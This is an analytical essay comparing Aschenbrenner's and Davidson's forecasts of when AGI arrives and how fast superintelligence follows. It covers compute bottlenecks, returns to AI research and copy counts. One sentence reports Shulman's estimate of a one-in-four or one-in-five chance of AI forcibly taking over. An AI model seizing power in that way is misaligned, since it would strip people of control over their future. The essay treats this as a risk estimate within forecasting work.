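K is experiment compute and L is labour, each measured relative to its starting level. The substitution parameter ρ is 1 if the inputs are perfect substitutes. When ρ is negative, a shortage of one input limits how much the other can add. In that case, if compute stays at 1 while labour grows without limit, L^ρ shrinks to zero and the speed approaches 2^(1/|ρ|).

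With ρ at −0.4, the ceiling is 2^2.5, or about 6 times the original speed. Ten times as much labour makes research 2.4 times as fast, and a million times as much makes it only 5.6 times as fast. A ceiling of 10x needs a ρ of about −0.3. In his 2023 report, Davidson used −0.5 as his best guess for how tasks combine in the economy, which would give a ceiling of 4x here. Giving compute a weight of 0.3 instead of 0.5 would also raise the ceiling, to about 20x with ρ at −0.4.

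Davidson has since replied that such economy-wide estimates may not apply to AI research. They describe ordinary industries in which the mix of workers and machines changes modestly, and a million-fold increase in labour is far larger than those changes. He also accepted a critic's point that the ratio of compute to researchers has already changed by orders of magnitude without either becoming a hard limit. He saw this as a reason to set ρ above −0.2 in the simple formula, which raises the ceiling to at least 32x. But he thought the point was weaker if researchers need experiments nearly as large as the biggest models.

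### Estimates from the AI labs

That distinction turned out to be decisive in the first estimates based on AI companies. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They looked at how the labs changed their mix of compute and staff as compute became cheaper relative to wages. From this they estimated the elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 if the inputs replace each other easily and zero if each is useless without more of the other. (A ρ of −0.4 corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.7.)

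The elasticity was 2.58 when they counted raw compute, so labour could readily replace compute. It fell to −0.10 when they instead counted the number of experiments a lab could run at the size of its largest models. A negative value makes no sense in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Raw compute had become much cheaper and the labs had bought far more of it, while the cost of each frontier experiment had risen faster than wages.

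The data are too limited to show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each company and year, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute. They assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption holds the number of possible frontier experiments almost constant, and they acknowledge that this could make their second estimate badly wrong.

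The disagreement is therefore about whether better software reduces the compute needed for the necessary experiments. If it does, a doubling of efficiency doubles both the number of AI researchers and the number of experiments they can run. Because both inputs grow together, an r above 1 is again enough for progress to accelerate. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Davidson, makes this case with the example of software efficient enough for anyone to train a GPT-3-sized model on a laptop. It also notes that OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from runs that used less than a thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

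If researchers must instead keep testing ideas near the frontier, the gain disappears. Better algorithms make both the experiments and the largest training runs more efficient, but developers use that efficiency to build a more capable frontier model, so a lab can still run only the same number of frontier experiments. Whitfill and Wu show that an explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as software improves, which they find implausible. Under that condition, they show, human researchers could set off an explosion without AI.

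In the middle case, where the elasticity is exactly 1, r has to be multiplied by labour's share of the research input before it is compared with 1. Chan and colleagues report central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three fields of AI, based on counts of people publishing papers. If compute's share were two-thirds, those values would fall to between 0.4 and 0.6. Even the highest estimate would exceed 1 only if labour's share were more than about half. Shulman noted in 2023 that labs' spending was moving heavily from salaries towards compute, so a share well below half is easy to believe.

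Eth and Davidson reach a less pessimistic result. They start from estimates of r for separate kinds of software and raise them to allow for better post-training and new abilities, each of which might double r, giving a range of about 1 to 4. They then lower the range to about 0.5 to 2 because the stock of hardware would be fixed. Part of their reason is that growing compute has let researchers pick the easy improvements at each new scale, which they couldn't do on a fixed number of chips. The final range extends well to either side of 1, and both adjustments rest on judgement rather than measurement.

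Tadepalli focuses on the cost of running AI, which determines how many automated researchers a lab can have. Dividing the growth rate of AI's running efficiency by that of lab staff gives an r of 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. For research to speed itself up in Tadepalli's model, AI must also take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough, which current trends make more likely. Both conditions hold in 49% of simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading that as the probability of an explosion, and the model leaves out experiment compute, whose inclusion would lower the figure.

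Algorithms may now be improving faster than Tadepalli assumes. The sixfold yearly gain in training efficiency that Ho and others estimated in December 2025 would give an r of about 2.1 by the same division. But labs were also buying much more compute each year. Chan and colleagues, who include Davidson and Eth, warn that estimates from such a period are likely to be too high for a world with fixed compute, because some of the gains attributed to researchers depended on larger computers. They call the evidence on compute "mixed".

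Another approach is to measure how much each improvement in AI helps the people building the next model. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if a one-point rise on Epoch's index of AI capabilities made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate, from reports of how much AI speeds up engineers, that the gain per point has been about 9% since coding agents arrived. The gain appears to be rising, so under their model it could reach 15% soon. The estimate is rough, and to improve it they ask AI companies to publish how fast their algorithms improve and how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI.

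## When AGI arrives and how fast superintelligence follows

Aschenbrenner thinks AI could do an AI researcher's job by the end of 2027. A year before his essay, Davidson's main simulation gave 2043 as the median date for AI that could automate all cognitive work. Most of this gap comes from their different estimates of the effective compute that AGI requires. They differ much less about what comes after AGI, since both think superintelligence could follow within about a year.

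### How Davidson gets his dates

Davidson first estimates how much compute developers would need to train AGI with 2020 algorithms. His median is 10^36 FLOP, about 50 billion times what OpenAI used to train GPT-4. He takes his range of estimates, with small changes, from Bio Anchors, an earlier forecasting framework that compares AI training with the human brain and evolution.

He then estimates how much compute it would take to train a weaker AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value. His best guess is 10^32 FLOP, which leaves a gap of 4 OOMs. He bases this gap on rough comparisons. OpenAI used about 300 times as much compute for GPT-3 as for GPT-2, and Davidson guesses that two more improvements of that size might cover the gap, which implies about 5 OOMs. A comparison with human brains gives a smaller gap. People with brains 10% bigger score about 5 IQ points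 higher, so by what he admits is a heroic extrapolation, a brain ten times as big would add about 120 points. A model ten times as big needs roughly 100 times the training compute, or 2 OOMs.

Finally, he simulates how quickly the largest training run would cross the gap. At each step, the model calculates which tasks AI can do and how much that speeds up hardware, software and economic growth. His simple calculation gave eight years. Modeling human investment more carefully raises this to about twelve, and adding AI's contribution to research cuts it to five. The median of about three years comes from the 10,000 simulation runs with varied parameters. Many of those runs have a smaller gap, and some assume that AI research is easier to automate than the rest of the economy.

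Davidson also adjusts the results using his own judgement, to allow for sudden jumps in ability and delays in putting AI to use. His median is still three years, but he sees a 10% chance of less than four months and a 10% chance of more than twenty years.

For readers who think his requirement is too high, he ran the simulation again with a lower one, whose median is near 10^31 FLOP. The table gives the dates by which AI could automate all cognitive tasks in each set of runs.

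| Median requirement | 10% chance by | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^36 FLOP | 2029.6 | 2032.7 | 2043.3 | 2070.3 |
| About 10^31 FLOP | 2027 | 2028.6 | 2033.7 | 2044.1 |

Lowering the requirement by five orders of magnitude brings the median date forward by almost ten years. It also shortens the median takeoff to 1.7 years, partly because a lower requirement leaves less room for a gap.

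### Aschenbrenner's forecast in Davidson's terms

Aschenbrenner never says how many FLOP AGI requires, but his forecast of effective compute can be compared with Davidson's thresholds. GPT-4 used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and his best guess of 5 more OOMs by the end of 2027 gives 2 × 10^30. That figure is relative to GPT-4's algorithms, whereas Davidson's thresholds are relative to 2020 algorithms. In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, part of Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner notes that OpenAI says it finished GPT-4's main training in 2022, so GPT-4 had about two years of algorithmic progress over GPT-3. At his usual rate, that adds 1 OOM, which gives 2 × 10^31 FLOP relative to 2020 algorithms.

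This 2 × 10^31 FLOP is a fifth of the 10^32 FLOP at which, by Davidson's best guess, AI does 20% of cognitive tasks, and 1/50,000 of what he thinks AGI needs. Aschenbrenner's full range of 3 to 6 OOMs runs from 2 × 10^29 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP, so only its upper end reaches the 20% level.

The comparison is slightly unfair to Aschenbrenner, because his 5 OOMs leave out unhobbling, which Davidson counts. The gains of 5 to 30 times in Epoch's survey would raise the total to between 10^32 and 6 × 10^32, just past the 20% level. Aschenbrenner's most optimistic figure, 3 OOMs from letting models think for much longer, would raise it to 2 × 10^34, still 50 times too little for AGI. Davidson also estimates that longer thinking might reduce the training run needed for full automation by 1 to 3 OOMs, but this is largely the same gain, so it can't count twice.

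Aschenbrenner also sets a lower bar, because his argument requires only AI that can do AI research, while Davidson's date is for AI that can do all cognitive work. Davidson agrees that research may be easier to automate, and gives the example of AI that can do 20% of tasks in the economy but 40% of those in research and development. But AI that can do 40% of research and development tasks is still far from replacing a researcher.

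If the requirement for AGI were near 10^31, Aschenbrenner's 2 × 10^31 would be enough more often than not. Davidson's median date would still be 2033, mainly because he expects effective compute to grow more slowly than Aschenbrenner does. The requirement therefore accounts for about ten of the 15 years between the end of 2027 and Davidson's main median.

Aschenbrenner argues for a low requirement by comparing models with schoolchildren. He thinks another jump like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4 would probably produce models that outperform PhDs and the best experts in a field. This is a weak basis for a date, because the comparison doesn't imply that going from high-schooler to expert takes the same compute as going from preschooler to high-schooler. GPT-4's ranking is also based largely on exams, which people finish in hours, while a research project takes months.

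He relies on unhobbling to make up the difference. He wants models to absorb a company's documents and past conversations as a new employee would, to think productively for the equivalent of weeks, and to use a computer as a person does. He suspects that a base model not much better than GPT-4 could then work as a "drop-in remote worker". If he is right, 5 OOMs is more than enough for AGI, and its arrival date depends mostly on how soon developers give models these three abilities.

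Davidson's requirement isn't firm either. He also works through examples at 10^33 and 10^39 FLOP, a million-fold range, and gets dates of 2038 and 2050. These are only 12 years apart because, in all of his examples, AI that can do part of the work speeds up the rest.

### The most likely year and the median

Aschenbrenner calls AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", which is weaker than "likely". Elsewhere he writes "We are on course for AGI by 2027", then warns that the error bars are large. He gives no percentages. In an addendum to the chapter, he accepts that people can reasonably disagree about the median date, but thinks the modal year, the single most likely one, should be "later this decade or so".

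Davidson's median year for AGI is 2043, but his most likely years are around 2030 because his forecast has a long tail of late dates. In his main set of runs, the chance of AGI arriving is about 3.2% a year between mid-2029 and late 2032, 2.8% a year from then until 2043, and 1.1% a year from 2043 to 2070. Measured by most likely year, he and Aschenbrenner are only a few years apart.

Aschenbrenner expects an early peak because he spreads his uncertainty over OOMs of effective compute instead of over calendar years. He expects developers to add about 10 OOMs this decade, whereas Moore's law (the steady improvement of computer chips) added 1 to 1.5 a decade at its fastest. He doesn't think this pace can last, because by the early 2030s companies will be spending about as much as they can afford, designers will have fully specialised chips for AI, and most of the available technical talent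 will already work in the field. If AGI hasn't arrived by then, he thinks it could be a long way off.

Shulman had made the same argument to Patel a year earlier. He said that in the 2000s he would have spread his guesses about the computation needed for AGI fairly evenly over values such as 10^25, 10^30 and 10^35 operations. A fraction of an insect's brain seemed too little, and repeating evolution by brute force seemed more than enough. By 2023 he expected the current growth in spending to cover about half of the remaining range over the next decade or so. An even spread then puts about half the probability in that period, if people ever build AGI, and he thought recent progress supported this.

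Shulman named no median year, but his reasoning implies roughly even odds by 2033 or a little later. That is about a decade before Davidson's median, even though Davidson built on Shulman's ideas. In *Carl Shulman on AI takeover mechanisms and more*, which quotes the second part of the interview, Shulman puts the chance of AI forcibly taking over at one in four or one in five. He might have said 10% in the 2000s, partly because he then expected much more time to prepare.

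Forecasters have since moved close to Shulman's estimate. As of February 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. In 2020, their median forecast was AGI in 50 years. The new figures almost match Davidson's runs with the lower requirement, though Metaculus defines AGI by four conditions that 80,000 Hours considers flawed.

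### From AGI to superintelligence

The weakest step in Aschenbrenner's calculation of 100 million automated researchers is the assumption that a far more capable model would cost no more per token than GPT-4. Under standard scaling laws, the cost of running a model grows with the square root of its training compute, so 5 more orders of magnitude would make each token about 300 times as expensive and reduce the 100 million researchers to about 300,000. Aschenbrenner expects better algorithms to offset most of the increase, but even 300,000 would be about a thousand times the research staff of a leading lab.

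He also considers running fewer copies at higher speed. In Situational Awareness he cites an estimate that 125 copies can be exchanged for one that runs 25 times as fast. That would leave about a million researchers working at roughly 100 times human speed. Total output would fall by four-fifths, but the researchers could finish a chain of dependent steps much sooner.

Davidson expects far more copies, about 10 trillion by the time developers can train AGI. He assumes that each one needs 10^16 FLOP a second with 2020 algorithms. A cluster that delivered 10^36 effective FLOP in about four months would perform 10^29 a second, enough to run 10 trillion copies. The number is so large because his training requirement is high, so developers would have an enormous amount of effective compute by the time they met it. The same arithmetic with Aschenbrenner's 2 × 10^31 FLOP gives 200 million copies,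 which is also what Aschenbrenner gets from token prices before he sets aside half the chips for experiments. The close match is partly luck, but it shows that Aschenbrenner's figure is compatible with Davidson's assumptions.

80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)* presents Shulman's argument with a smaller number. It describes the supply of outstanding AI researchers growing from 10,000 to 10 million or more if AI could match top professionals while using as little power as a human brain.

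Davidson expects superintelligence to follow AGI in less than a year, mainly because of faster software progress. Software efficiency was already doubling about once a year through human effort alone. AGI would increase the thinking that goes into software research more than tenfold, and would work without sleep and perhaps much faster than people, so he expects the first doubling after AGI to take a month or less. He also expects computing power to be growing very quickly by then, because earlier AI would have spent years improving chip design and manufacturing. He mentions several things that could slow progress, such as expensive experiments and training runs that take months, but still expects the transition to take less than a year.

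Aschenbrenner is slightly more cautious than Davidson, since his main expectation allows for up to a few years between AGI and superintelligence. He also measures from an earlier point, when AI can fully automate AI research but perhaps not all other work. His forecast relies on better algorithms alone, while Davidson's also includes new hardware.

Aschenbrenner also gives a slower schedule, in case the last parts of a researcher's job are hard to automate. On this schedule, an automated engineer with blind spots makes work 1.5 to 2 times as fast in 2026 or 2027. In 2027 or 2028, AI does more than 90% of the research and progress is at least three times as fast. By 2028 or 2029, no human bottlenecks remain, progress is at least ten times as fast, and superintelligence follows.

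Progress in Davidson's simulations speeds up in a similar way before AGI. Five years before full automation, the median doubling time for software is 2.4 years. It falls to 1.2 years with two years left and to 0.2 years with one year left, when software is improving twelve times as fast as at the start. Aschenbrenner's slower schedule is about as abrupt as Davidson's median, but comes much sooner.

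### Later estimates

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden start with AI that replaces each researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. They hold computing power constant and vary three quantities: the initial speed-up in software progress, the returns to research, and how far software can improve. They put the initial speed-up at 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8, close to Aschenbrenner's tenfold. They put the limit of software progress 6 to 16 OOMs away, which leaves room for his 5.

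Davidson and Houlden find about a 60% chance that AI makes at least three years of progress in one year, and a 20% chance of at least ten. Those are years of total progress at recent rates, from compute and software together. They attribute half of recent progress to software, so Aschenbrenner's decade of algorithmic progress is equivalent to five years on their scale, and its probability must lie between 20% and 60%. His main expectation therefore has roughly even odds in their model, or somewhat worse. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact numbers, which depend heavily on a guess about the limits of software.

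Ege Erdil, whose estimate of progress in image recognition Aschenbrenner used, doubted in a 2025 article with Matthew Barnett that a software explosion would last for more than one OOM of algorithmic progress. The article appeared on Epoch AI's website, and Davidson and Houlden cite it. One OOM is two years of progress at Aschenbrenner's trend rate, and he expects an explosion to produce five.
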